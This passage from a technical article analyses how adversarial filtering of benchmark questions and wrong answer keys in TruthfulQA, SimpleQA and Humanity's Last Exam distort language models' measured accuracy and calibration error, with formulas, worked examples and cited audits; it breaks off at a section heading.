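In work on classifiers, the problem that $V$ measures is called grouping loss. Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, break the expected value of scoring rules such as the Brier score into parts, one of which is grouping loss. It arises when a classifier gives the same score to cases whose true probabilities differ. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, show that for the Brier score, grouping loss is the variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same score, averaged over the scores. Their true probability is the chance that a case belongs to a class. If it is instead the chance that a model answers a question correctly, grouping loss is the average of $V$ over the pool.

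A calibrated classifier can still have grouping loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues imagine one that assigns a 60% risk of cancer to a group of patients. Overall, 60% of them have cancer, but the group could contain one subgroup in which everyone has it and another in which only 20% do.

An eight-case example from Kull and Flach shows how selection would lower accuracy at one level of confidence but not at another. Four of the cases would get a score of 75% after calibration, although the true probability is 100% for two and 50% for the other two. The remaining four would get 50%, which is the true probability for each. If the cases are questions and the probabilities are a model's chances of answering correctly, one filtering attempt lowers accuracy at 75% confidence to 50%, because the model never fails the two certain questions and the filter drops them. Accuracy at 50% confidence stays at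 50%.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues explain that grouping loss is hard to estimate because researchers usually see only one outcome per case, not the probability behind it. Their method finds a lower bound on the loss by dividing cases with the same score into regions and comparing the regions' average outcomes. The problem is easier with a language model because a researcher can ask it the same question many times.

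Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, looked for grouping loss in small open models. They asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and measured its confidence by how consistent its repeated answers were. Overall, the model was close to calibrated. By nationality, its calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. It was also worse for less well-known people. An error filter would keep a disproportionate number of questions from the groups in which accuracy is lowest at a given confidence.

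Chen and colleagues also compared stated confidence with the consistency measure, using two models and three kinds of question, about birth dates, company founders and composers. The estimated grouping loss was higher for stated confidence in five of the six comparisons, and about ten times as high for Mistral-7B on composers. This is relevant to Humanity's Last Exam, whose calibration errors are based on stated confidence.

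In a newer study, Matta and colleagues put 1,500 SimpleQA questions to Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open reasoning model, and sampled 16 answers to each. They then compared how well answer frequency and stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Answer frequency had an AUROC of 0.825, while stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.559, not much better than guessing. The model stated near-certainty for both right and wrong answers.

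The two measures covered the same questions, so the difference between them isn't due to SimpleQA's filter. The difference suggests that questions with almost the same stated confidence differed widely in how likely the model was to answer them correctly. But part of answer frequency's advantage may arise because Matta and colleagues scored all the sampled answers, so the measure also scores better when it separates a common right answer from a rare wrong one to the same question.

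*Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) studies a related problem, combining calibration research with methods for automatically finding groups of cases where a model does badly.

The formula is also relevant to the argument that a calibrated model should state low confidence on Humanity's Last Exam. Calibration requires a model's confidence to match its chance of success only on average, not on each question. A calibrated model with high confidence on the exam has a real weakness, because it doesn't distinguish its hard questions from its easy ones. But across the pool, it may still be right on 90% of the answers to which it assigns 90% confidence.

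### How the retention rule changes the result

Real filters usually require more than one attempt. Suppose a rule keeps a question with probability $k(p)$. At confidence $c$, accuracy on fresh attempts is then

$$\frac{E[p\,k(p)]}{E[k(p)]} = c + \frac{\text{Cov}(p, k(p))}{E[k(p)]}.$$

The covariance is negative whenever the rule favours hard questions and the group contains questions of different difficulty. With one attempt, $k(p)$ is $1-p$ and the covariance is $-V$, which gives the earlier formula.

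Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering correctly on half the questions in a pool and a 30% chance on the other half. The model answers each question four times independently, and a filter keeps or drops the question based on the results. Let $p$ be the model's chance of answering a given question correctly. An "any wrong" rule keeps the question if at least one answer is wrong, which has probability $1-p^4$. An "all wrong" rule keeps it only if all four are wrong, which has probability $(1-p)^4$.

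| | Pool | Any wrong | All wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of keeping an easy question | – | 18.5% | 0.0006% |
| Chance of keeping a hard question | – | 99.2% | 24.0% |
| Easy questions as a share of the set | 50% | 15.8% | 0.003% |
| Accuracy on fresh attempts | 62.5% | 40.2% | 30.0% |

Three models could have these same chances of answering correctly and all be calibrated on the pool. The first can't distinguish easy questions from hard ones and gives 62.5% confidence to everything. The second always can, and gives 95% to the easy questions and 30% to the hard ones. The third classifies each kind correctly four times out of five. It gives 82% to the questions it classifies as easy and 43% to those it classifies as hard, which matches its accuracy on each group.

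| Confidence given | ECE on the pool | ECE after "any wrong" | ECE after "all wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62.5% throughout | 0 | 22 points | 32.5 points |
| 82% or 43% | 0 | 14 points | 21 points |
| 95% or 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model that always recognises the easy questions stays calibrated under both rules, because all the questions at each of its confidence levels are equally hard for it. But its AUROC falls from 0.85 on the pool to 0.68 under "any wrong" and 0.50 under "all wrong". Almost no easy questions remain under the stricter rule, so nearly every answer has the same 30% confidence and the answers can't be ranked by it. Anyone who saw only the filtered results would conclude that the model's confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

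Adding attempts has opposite effects under the two rules. With twenty attempts instead of four, "any wrong" would keep 64% of the easy questions, because in that many tries the model will probably make at least one mistake even on a question it nearly always gets right. Accuracy would recover to 55%. Under "all wrong", more attempts remove more of the easy questions, but accuracy on fresh attempts can't fall below 30%, the model's accuracy on the hardest questions in this pool.

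The pattern also holds with more than two kinds of question. Suppose the model's chances of success are spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions, and it always states 50% confidence. If four attempts are used to select questions, accuracy on the selected questions is 42% under "any wrong" and 17% under "all wrong".

TruthfulQA, for its filtered questions, and SimpleQA use selection rules close to "any wrong", and Humanity's Last Exam uses an "all wrong" rule for its exact-match questions.

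### Where the assumptions fail

The calculations use the same chance of success for all four attempts. This is reasonable for repeated samples from one model, but wrong for a group of filter models of different strength. A weak model makes most of the errors that get questions kept under "any wrong", and a strong model's correct answers cause most of the rejections under "all wrong". The strictness of either rule is then a poorer guide to how hard the kept questions are for any particular model in the group.

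A model may also have a different chance of success with the prompt that Wei and colleagues used to measure stated confidence than it had while the trainers were writing SimpleQA's questions. If the two chances are only loosely related, errors during collection predict errors on the test less well, and selection has less effect than the formula implies.

Another assumption is that the model states the same confidence on a question whichever answer it gives. In practice, a model may state 90% when it gives the right answer and 60% when it gives a wrong one. Its confidence then carries information about the particular attempt as well as the difficulty of the question, so the formula would need the chance of success given both the question and the stated confidence.

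The derivation also assumes that the filter selects from a fixed pool, but question writers for Humanity's Last Exam could revise their questions. The model may be less likely to answer a revised question correctly than any question in the original pool, so revision can push accuracy below the minimum that selection alone could reach.

The assumption that matters most is that the model was calibrated on the pool. If it wasn't, let $a$ be its accuracy on the pool's questions at confidence $c$. After one filtering attempt its overconfidence at that level is

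$$(c - a) + \frac{V}{1-a}.$$

The first term is the overconfidence the model already had, and the second is the overconfidence that selection adds. For example, a model might state 90% confidence on questions of which it gets 80% right, with its chance of being right varying across questions with a variance of 0.04. It starts out 10 points overconfident, and selection adds another 20. Another model might state 90% confidence, get 60% right, and have the same chance of being right on every question, so it is 30 points overconfident both before and after selection. The two models have the same confidence and accuracy on the finished benchmark, and only their answers to the discarded questions would distinguish them.

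## How far the selection affects models that were not used in it

The calculations so far assume that the model being tested also filtered the questions, but most models that researchers score today played no part in the filtering. SimpleQA's filter models were versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and those of Humanity's Last Exam date from 2024. Filtering can still make a newer model, or one from another company, look overconfident, but only if it tends to fail on the same questions as the filter models.

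### One model filters, another takes the test

Let $p$ be the evaluated model's chance of answering a given question correctly, and $q$ the filter model's chance. The filter model answers each question once, and the benchmark maker keeps the questions it gets wrong, so a question survives with probability $1-q$. Take all the questions to which the evaluated model gives confidence $c$, and suppose the model is calibrated, so that the average of $p$ over this group is $c$. Suppose also that, on any given question, luck on one model's attempt has no bearing on the other's. With $E$ for the average over the group and $\bar{q}$ for the average of $q$, the evaluated model's accuracy on the kept questions is

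$$\frac{E[p(1-q)]}{E[1-q]} = \frac{c - E[pq]}{1-\bar{q}} = \frac{c - c\bar{q} - \text{Cov}(p,q \mid c)}{1-\bar{q}} = c - \frac{\text{Cov}(p,q \mid c)}{1-\bar{q}}.$$

The covariance is the average of $pq$ minus the product of the averages of $p$ and $q$. It is positive when questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. If the two models are the same, the covariance equals the variance $V$ and the formula reduces to the one for a single model.

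The bias carries over to the extent that the two models fail on the same questions and the evaluated model's confidence doesn't distinguish those questions from the others. If its confidence separates its hard questions from its easy ones, $p$ is constant within each level of confidence. The covariance is then zero, and no other model's filter can make the evaluated model look overconfident.

For example, suppose a model gives 80% confidence to a group of questions. It always gets half of them right and has a 60% chance on each of the rest. Here are four possible filter models, each with an average accuracy of 70% on the group:

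| Filter model's chance on the easier half | Filter model's chance on the harder half | Covariance | Evaluated model's accuracy after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 45% | 0.05 | 63% |
| 72% | 68% | 0.004 | 79% |
| 70% | 70% | 0 | 80% |
| 45% | 95% | −0.05 | 97% |

With strong overlap (first row), the evaluated model looks 17 points overconfident, nearly as much as if it had filtered the questions itself, which would have lowered its accuracy to 60%. With weak overlap (second row), it looks 1 point overconfident. In the last row, the filter model fails mainly on questions the evaluated model finds easy, so the selection makes the evaluated model look underconfident.

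A strict selection rule can turn a weak overlap into a noticeable bias. Suppose six filter models all have the chances in the second row, and the benchmark maker keeps a question only if all six get it wrong, as Humanity's Last Exam does for text-only exact-match questions. The evaluated model's accuracy then falls to 72%, because each filter model slightly shifts the selection toward the harder half and the six effects multiply. Under a rule like SimpleQA's, which would keep a question if at least one of four such models gets it wrong, accuracy stays at 79%.

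### Filtered and unfiltered questions in TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA offers the most direct evidence, because 437 of its questions went through the filter and 380 did not. Lin and colleagues rated each answer for truth on a scale from 0 to 1 and published the average for all the questions and for the unfiltered ones alone. The average for the filtered questions follows by subtraction. In this table, the scores are out of 100:

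| Model | Filtered questions | Unfiltered questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-175B, prompt used for filtering | 14.4 | 28.4 | 14.0 |
| GPT-3-175B, "helpful" prompt | 57.8 | 59.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-3-6.7B | 21.7 | 25.8 | 4.1 |
| GPT-3-1.3B | 30.3 | 31.6 | 1.3 |
| GPT-3-350M | 28.8 | 37.8 | 9.0 |
| GPT-J-6B | 23.8 | 28.7 | 4.9 |
| GPT-2-1.5B | 28.9 | 29.8 | 0.9 |
| UnifiedQA-2.8B | 39.6 | 37.5 | −2.1 |

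The filter model scored 14 points lower on the filtered questions. The ten models from other families that Lin and colleagues tested scored about 2 points lower on average. With groups of this size, chance could easily produce a 6-point difference for a single model, so the filter may have had no effect on these models.

If the later, unfiltered questions had simply been easier, the other model families should also have done clearly better on them, and they did not. Most of the 14 points therefore probably come from the filter. The filter's true effect on GPT-3-175B could be even larger, because the writers already knew that model's weaknesses when they wrote the unfiltered questions.

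The evidence for the filter model's close relatives is mixed. In Haimes and colleagues' study, the GPT-3 models that did better on the unfiltered part were Babbage-002 and Davinci-002. Among the smaller GPT-3 models in the table, the difference ranges from 1 to 9 points and doesn't grow steadily with size.

The selection affected even the filter model much less when Lin and colleagues changed its prompt. In four other settings, including one with no prompt, the difference was about 5 to 7 points. The difference almost disappeared with the "helpful" prompt, which told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain. Such a reply counts as true, so part of that change comes from the model declining to answer more often.

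TruthfulQA's best-known result is that larger models were less truthful, and the filter doesn't explain it. Lin and colleagues did not filter with GPT-Neo or GPT-J, yet the largest model in that family was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. On the unfiltered questions alone, the score also fell from 38.4 for the smallest model in the family to 28.7 for the largest, and from 37.8 to 28.4 for GPT-3.

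Lin and colleagues think the two families make similar errors because both learned the same popular misconceptions from similar text. To test this, they changed a few words in each question so that it no longer involved a misconception. For example, GPT-3-175B wrongly gave China as the origin of fortune cookies but correctly gave the United States as the origin of chocolate chip cookies. In every family, larger models did better than smaller ones on the altered questions.

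The choice of misconceptions as a subject therefore made TruthfulQA hard for all the models, while the filter made it harder mainly for one. If confidence stays the same, a 14-point drop in accuracy adds 14 points of overconfidence.

### SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam

SimpleQA has no unfiltered questions, so the closest thing to such a comparison is Wei and colleagues' check with Anthropic's Claude models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4o answered 38.2%. Wei and colleagues concluded that SimpleQA is probably challenging for leading models in general.

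The check is weaker than it looks because Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 35% of the questions, while GPT-4o declined only 1%. On the questions they attempted, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 44.5% of the time and GPT-4o 38.0%, but this comparison is also inconclusive, since a model that declines often may be skipping the questions it finds hardest. Even a fair comparison on the finished benchmark couldn't separate the effect of the filter from the effect of the facts being obscure. Separating them would require testing both models on the questions that the trainers discarded.

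For Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues reported the accuracy of several models that took no part in the filtering. Two of these, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, can't read images, so this table covers only the text questions:

| Model | Used as a filter model | Accuracy on text questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 2.3% |
| Grok 2 | no | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | 4.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | yes | 4.6% |
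| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | no | 6.6% |
| o1 | yes | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | no | 8.5% |
| o3-mini | no | 13.4% |

The models not used in the filter scored higher on average, but they also differ from the filter models in ability. Three of the four are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, compared with one of the four filter models in the table. Grok 2, the exception, scored lower than every filter model except GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1 scored about the same as o1, a reasoning model that was used in the filter.

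Most of o3-mini's lead over o1 comes from mathematics and physics. It answered 18.6% of the mathematics questions correctly, compared with 7.4% for o1, and 15.3% of the physics questions, compared with 6.9%. It did slightly worse than o1 in chemistry and the humanities. If o3-mini had gained mainly because it wasn't used to select the questions, its lead should have been more even across subjects, so it is probably better at mathematics and physics.

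These low scores show that the finished exam was also hard for models that weren't used in the filter, but not how much the filter lowered their scores. Grok 2 might have scored nearly as low on all the questions the experts submitted.

### Fairness and rankings

A filter that lowers one model's score more than another's can also change which model scores higher. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied this with 18 language models and four existing test sets. They used the AFLite algorithm, which trains many simple classifiers on a model's internal representations of the examples and removes the examples that most of these classifiers get right. They ran it once for each model to compare how different filter models change the same pool of examples.

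Stronger filter models generally made the sets harder for all the models. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing would score about 33%. The covariance between these models' successes must therefore have been large. However, the models were all trained in similar ways and are much smaller than today's chatbots.

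The models' ranking changed from one filter to another. On MNLI and a similar test, the scores were so close that a few questions could move a model several places. On two harder common-sense tests, the stronger models still tended to rank higher, though not in a consistent order. When a model was tested on questions filtered by a copy of itself, it usually fell several places and never rose. Only the weakest models kept their rank, because they had little or no room to fall.

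The weakest models did slightly better on three of the tests as the filter models got stronger. One explanation Phang and colleagues offer is that weak models follow simple rules of thumb. A weak filter model therefore keeps the examples on which those rules fail, while a strong one gets many of these examples right and removes them. In terms of the formula, the weak models' errors overlapped less with those of the strong filter models.

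Phang and colleagues found a similar pattern in Adversarial NLI. In the second and third rounds, most of the models they tested scored about at chance, but RoBERTa-large, the type of model used as the filter, scored clearly below it. They had too few such datasets to draw firm conclusions. They advise against measuring a benchmark's difficulty with its own filter models.

The same unfairness can affect a ranking by calibration error. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence. If the first was used to filter the questions and the second overlaps with it only weakly, their accuracies on the kept questions could be 60% and 79%, as in the examples above. A leaderboard would then show the first as 20 points overconfident and the second as nearly calibrated, although they were equally calibrated on the full pool.

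### How often language models fail together

The covariance depends on how often two models fail on the same questions. Lin and colleagues published counts that allow a rough estimate of this for TruthfulQA. The largest models in their four families gave truthful answers to 20%, 27%, 29% and 54% of the questions. If the models had failed independently, all four would have been untruthful on 19% of the questions and all four truthful on 1%. The actual figures were 26% and 4%. The counts imply an average correlation of about 0.17 between two models' marks.

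If two models are equally accurate on the pool and always repeat their answers, this correlation is the share of the bias that carries over from one to the other, so with a correlation of 0.17, 17% would carry over. That is close to the result of comparing filtered and unfiltered questions, where the models from other families lost about 2 points and the filter model lost 14. The 0.17 figure is only a rough guide to other benchmarks, because it comes from four old models on questions that the filter had already selected. It also covers all the questions together, while the formula needs the overlap within each level of confidence.

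Newer studies cover many more models, but they measure how often two models give the same wrong answer, which is slightly different. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines the stored answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

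Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. This suggests that SimpleQA's filter, which used only OpenAI models, may have affected other OpenAI models of that time more than Claude. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This suggests that the leading models of different companies may share more of their errors than TruthfulQA's older models did.

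Kim and colleagues' figures can't replace the covariance, because two models can give the same wrong answer whenever they both fail and still rarely fail on the same questions. The figures do suggest that models often fail for a common reason. If both models favor the same wrong option, the evaluated model is also likely to choose it with high confidence. A filter adds most to a model's apparent overconfidence when it selects questions like these.

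Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, come closer to measuring shared failure. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks, including TruthfulQA and Humanity's Last Exam, and asked each question five times. For each pair of models, they measured how often both gave the same wrong answer among the cases where at least one was wrong. They then subtracted the rate expected by chance, accounting for each model's error rate and for wrong answers that models in general tend to give, and rescaled the result so that 0 means chance and 1 means complete agreement.

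The average across the benchmarks was 0.17 for the pairs of models with the most similar writing patterns and 0.09 for the least similar, so even very different models failed together more often than chance predicts. This measure still combines how often two models fail together with how often they then agree, and its 0.17 isn't comparable with the correlation estimated from TruthfulQA. On benchmarks that had already been filtered, it also covers only the questions that survived, while the formula requires the overlap on the whole candidate pool.

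*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how much models' errors overlap and differ. When models got one of its multiple-choice questions wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the 90.5% of the best single model. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. A benchmark maker who kept only the questions that all 15 got wrong would therefore keep 1.6% of them, compared with 9.5% if they kept every question the best model got wrong. Some of the right answers were probably lucky guesses, so the 98.4% overstates how much the models' knowledge differs.

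### When models outgrow the filter

A fixed filter has less effect as the evaluated models improve. Suppose a filter model gets 600 of 1,000 candidate questions right, and a benchmark maker keeps the other 400. Later models get all of those 600 right, plus a growing number of the 400. Each model gives the same answer every time it is asked a question, and its stated confidence on every question equals its accuracy on all 1,000.

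| Model | Accuracy on the pool | Accuracy on the kept questions | Overconfidence on the kept questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter model | 60% | 0% | 60 points |
| A slightly better model | 70% | 25% | 45 points |
| A much better model | 90% | 75% | 15 points |
| A nearly perfect model | 98% | 95% | 3 points |

If $Q$ is the filter model's accuracy on the pool and $A$ the later model's, the overconfidence in the last column is

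$$\frac{Q(1-A)}{1-Q}.$$

Each later model's error rate is two and a half times as high on the kept questions as on the pool, because all its errors are among the kept questions. A single filtering attempt can't add more bias than this for a calibrated model at least as accurate as the filter model. The relative increase is the same for each model, but the bias shrinks in proportion to the model's remaining errors. For the nearly perfect model, the error rate is 2% on the pool and 5% on the kept questions.

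The published scores for the filter models are now old. On SimpleQA, o1-preview scored highest of the models Wei and colleagues tested in 2024, with 42.7%. On Humanity's Last Exam, no filter model in Phan and colleagues' main results scored above 8.0%, but they thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) corrected many of the exam's questions in *HLE-Verified* and tested eight leading models on both versions. Where the original question or its reference answer was wrong, correcting it raised average accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points. The models therefore averaged at least 30% on these corrected questions, far above the filter models' scores on the whole exam, though the corrections may have made some questions easier.

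Access to a search tool should further weaken the effect of the selection on a model's score, because the model can look up facts it hasn't learned. Wikipedia is one of the sources for about 3,500 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. A score obtained with search is therefore weak evidence of how much the model's own knowledge gaps overlap with those of the filter models.

Accuracy on an old benchmark can also rise because its questions have entered the training data. When Haimes and colleagues tested 20 models on their matching set of TruthfulQA questions, some scored as much as 16 points higher on the published questions than on the new ones. If a model's confidence rises less than its accuracy, the model looks less overconfident, which partly hides the effect of the filter.

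Benchmark makers can also repeat the selection with newer models. Phan and colleagues plan a regularly updated version of the exam, HLE-Rolling, for when models approach the top score on the original. If they test its new questions on the leading models of the day, the choice of questions will depend on those models' errors.

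## How the filter gathers questions with wrong or disputed answers

A better model can answer more of the hard questions that the filter selects, but it can't correct a wrong answer key. When the reference answer is wrong, a correct response counts as an error, so the question passes the filter during collection and then counts against every later model that answers it correctly. As before, the figures in examples without a named source are invented.

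### Why wrong keys pass the filter

Suppose 30 of 1,000 candidate questions, or 3%, have a wrong reference answer, and the filter model gets 90% of the other 970 right. It makes 97 real errors on those 970. Its answers to the other 30 almost never match the wrong reference answers, so they count as errors too. The filter keeps these 127 questions, and 30 of them, or 24%, have wrong reference answers.

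A stronger filter model increases the share of kept questions that have wrong answer keys. If the model answered 99% of the sound questions correctly, it would make only about 10 real errors, and three quarters of the kept questions would have wrong keys. The filter removes a question with a wrong key only when the model makes the same mistake as the question writer.

The retention rule matters as well. In this table, 3% of the candidates have wrong keys, no model ever matches a wrong key, and the filter models have equal and independent chances of answering a sound question correctly:

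| Chance that each model is right on a sound question | Wrong keys among questions kept by SimpleQA's rule | Wrong keys among questions kept by the exact-match rule of Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 3% | 66% |
| 10% | 3% | 5% |

SimpleQA's rule lets most sound questions through, so the share of questions with wrong answer keys barely rises. Under the stricter rule, the increase depends on how hard the sound questions are. Humanity's Last Exam gives a rough idea of the scale. It logged 70,000 attempts, and 13,000 questions got past the filter models. If every attempt had been a separate question, 3% had had wrong keys, and all 2,100 of those had passed, they would have made up 16% of the questions that got through. The attempts include resubmissions, so the real concentration was weaker.

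Human review after the filter can reduce the share of questions with wrong keys. Suppose a reviewer checks the 127 kept questions and rejects four fifths of those with wrong keys, along with 5% of the sound ones. Wrong keys then fall from 24% of the set to 6%, which is still twice their share of the candidates.

SimpleQA's second trainer checked each reference answer by answering the question independently. The reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam did a weaker check, because Phan and colleagues did not expect them to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes.

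An auditor can also find wrong answer keys by rechecking the questions that most models miss, because wrong keys are concentrated there. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, took 73 multiple-choice questions from three existing exams and rechecked those that at most one model had answered correctly. Two of the keys were wrong, both in a high-school exam. One question asked for the names of three sampling methods in order, and the key had swapped the first two.

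### What a wrong key does to the calibration error

When the answer key is wrong, a confident correct answer is scored as a confident error. Suppose the filter model in the first example states 90% confidence on every question and is actually right on 27 of the 30 questions with wrong keys. Its measured accuracy on the 127 kept questions is zero, so it looks 90 points overconfident. Its true accuracy is 27 out of 127, or 21%, so errors in the answer key account for 21 of the 90 points.

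When a question's answer key is wrong, a fresh attempt doesn't help, because the model is marked wrong each time it gives the right answer. This happens whether or not the evaluated model fails on the same questions as the filter model. If a share $w$ of the finished benchmark has wrong keys, and a model answers a share $a$ of those questions correctly, the wrong keys lower its measured accuracy by $wa$ and raise its measured overconfidence by the same amount.

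The effect therefore grows as models improve. On a benchmark with 15% wrong keys, a model that is right on 5% of the affected questions loses less than 1 point of accuracy, while one that is right on 90% loses 13.5 points. Wrong keys can't lower accuracy by more than $w$ or, with fixed bins, raise ECE by more than $w$. The purpose of an audit is to find $w$.

### Audits of the answer keys

For SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues had a third trainer answer 1,000 questions picked at random from the finished set. The automatic grader marked 56 of the answers wrong, and Wei and colleagues examined each one:

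| Reason for the mark | Answers |
|---|---|
| The grader was wrong and the answer was right | 15 |
| The trainer answered incompletely | 7 |
| The trainer contradicted their own source | 6 |
| The question or its reference answer was faulty | 28 |

Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty. Some are ambiguous, such as a question about the distance between two cities that doesn't specify driving or flying. Others have conflicting sources, such as a question about the date Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve, and still others have more than one right answer.

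The same 56 answers are a real example of this concentration. Faults in 2.8% of the questions caused half of the trainer's apparent errors, while the trainer's own mistakes caused fewer than a quarter. Faulty questions would also account for a large share of an accurate model's apparent errors.

The 3% could be too low because it assumes that the grader never passed a wrong answer. It also excludes any error that the third trainer repeated by relying on the same mistaken web page as the first two.

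Humanity's Last Exam has a much higher rate. After two audits of 200 questions each, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the reference answers in the public set. Sampling error alone leaves a margin of about 5 points either way. Some of the disputed answers may also be correct, since the expert who disagrees may be mistaken.

FutureHouse, a research organisation that develops AI for science, published a higher estimate in July 2025, under a headline that described about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers as likely wrong. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse used human review and AI analysis to check the answers against published literature. The 29% includes misleading answers as well as incorrect ones. FutureHouse also released a vetted set of 149 questions.

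Phan and colleagues responded with their own review of a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions and found about 18% disagreement. They argue that the figure depends on how many reviewers have to object. Theirs would be 25% if one objection were enough to count a question as disputed.

The choice of rule could account for 7 of the 11 percentage points between 18% and 29%, and differences in the questions sampled or the standard of proof could account for the rest. Neither rule is clearly right. Counting every lone objection includes reviewers' mistakes, but on a very specialised question the lone objector may be the only reviewer who knows the subject.

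Physicists have since checked part of the exam because they needed reliable answers for a study of whether models can spot errors in each other's reasoning. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions that had no image, asked for an exact answer and required several steps of reasoning. The reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible for 16 of them.

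They also found questions with more than one defensible answer. One question, on metal fatigue, requires assuming a maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer assumes ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, and a model that assumes one million gets no credit.

If 15.4% of the exam's questions have wrong answers in the key, correcting them could raise a model's accuracy by at most 15.4 points. For a model that states high confidence on every question, the calibration error would fall by about as much as accuracy rose. The first published calibration errors were above 70%, so wrong answers in the key could explain only a minor part of them.

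### Correcting Humanity's Last Exam

The corrected version of the exam by Zhai and colleagues, from Alibaba and its Qwen model team, provides a test of this. They sorted the 2,500 questions into 668 that they verified without changes, 1,143 that they revised and 689 that they could not settle. The boundary between the first two groups is not sharp, since in the first version of the paper, from February 2026, they counted 641 as verified and 1,170 as revised.

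Some of the 1,143 revised questions had correct reference answers and needed changes only to the worked solution, which doesn't affect the score. When the reference answer was at fault, it was usually incorrect rather than incomplete or badly formatted. For example, one answer gave the reticular formation as the origin of a complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements. The corrected answer is the midbrain.

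Other corrections are more open to argument. In speculative decoding, one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it. One question was what the acceptance rate should be if both are the same model. The original answer was slightly below 1, because the two steps can round numbers differently on real hardware. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is correct in theory, although an engineer could defend the original.

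Their results also bear on the FutureHouse dispute. Of the biology and medicine questions that did not pass unchanged, 38% had an invalid answer. If 73% of the questions in these subjects did not pass unchanged, the same rate as for the whole exam, then 28% of all biology and medicine questions would have an invalid answer, which is close to FutureHouse's figure.

Zhai and colleagues then tested models on the text-only questions, using the exam's official formula for calibration error. The revised questions in this table are only those whose problem or reference answer changed. Each cell gives the result before and after correction:

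| Model | Accuracy, all questions | Calibration error, all questions | Accuracy, revised questions | Calibration error, revised questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% → 48.2% | 56 → 49 | 19.0% → 48.9% | 74 → 45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% → 46.8% | 40 → 32 | 20.0% → 50.2% | 59 → 27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% → 43.3% | 45 → 36 | 14.4% → 52.5% | 63 → 28 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% → 36.4% | 56 → 46 | 7.9% → 47.5% | 70 → 28 |
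| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% → 29.0% | 73 → 63 | 8.3% → 43.1% | 83 → 47 |

For most models, the gain on all questions is about 26% of the gain on the revised ones. This suggests that Zhai and colleagues changed the problem or reference answer in about a quarter of the text-only questions.

Measured over all questions, the calibration errors in the table fell by 7 to 10 points after the corrections, between an eighth and a fifth of their original size, to 32 to 63 points. Nearly all of the drop comes from the rise in accuracy, because the models' average confidence hardly changed. Some of the remaining error may come from wrong answer keys among the 689 unsettled questions.

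The models' confidence rose by 2 to 11 points on questions whose wording Zhai and colleagues had repaired. Apparently the models had been somewhat less sure when a question was unclear or contradictory. A wrong answer key can't lower their confidence in this way, because they see only the question.

### Whether the models' own answers shaped the corrections

If the people correcting a benchmark rely on models' answers, they may replace a correct reference answer with a wrong one that models tend to give. The benchmark would then score that wrong answer as correct, making the models' measured accuracy too high and their measured calibration error too low.

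Zhai and colleagues used models at both stages of their work. In the first, outside experts judged each question, and several leading models each attempted it eight times. Systematic failure by strong models could prompt the experts to look at the question again. A wrong answer key that the models happened to match would not prompt this second look, so the process was better at finding faults that lowered scores than faults that raised them.

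In the second stage, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections. A model also proposed some, given the original answer and earlier models' responses to the question. Models also chose between candidate corrections and checked the result. Internal experts made the final decision. Zhai and colleagues state that they treated the models' output as supporting evidence and did not take agreement between models as proof.

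After correction, every model in the table did better on the revised questions than on the exam as a whole. Grok 4.1, for example, scored 43% on the revised questions and 29% on the whole exam. The models' part in the corrections could explain this pattern, but so could the filter. An easy question can pass the filter if its answer key is wrong, so the revised questions should be easier than the rest once their keys are right. Experts who had seen no model's answers could distinguish between the two explanations by solving a sample of the revised questions again.

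### Cleaning SimpleQA and filtering it again

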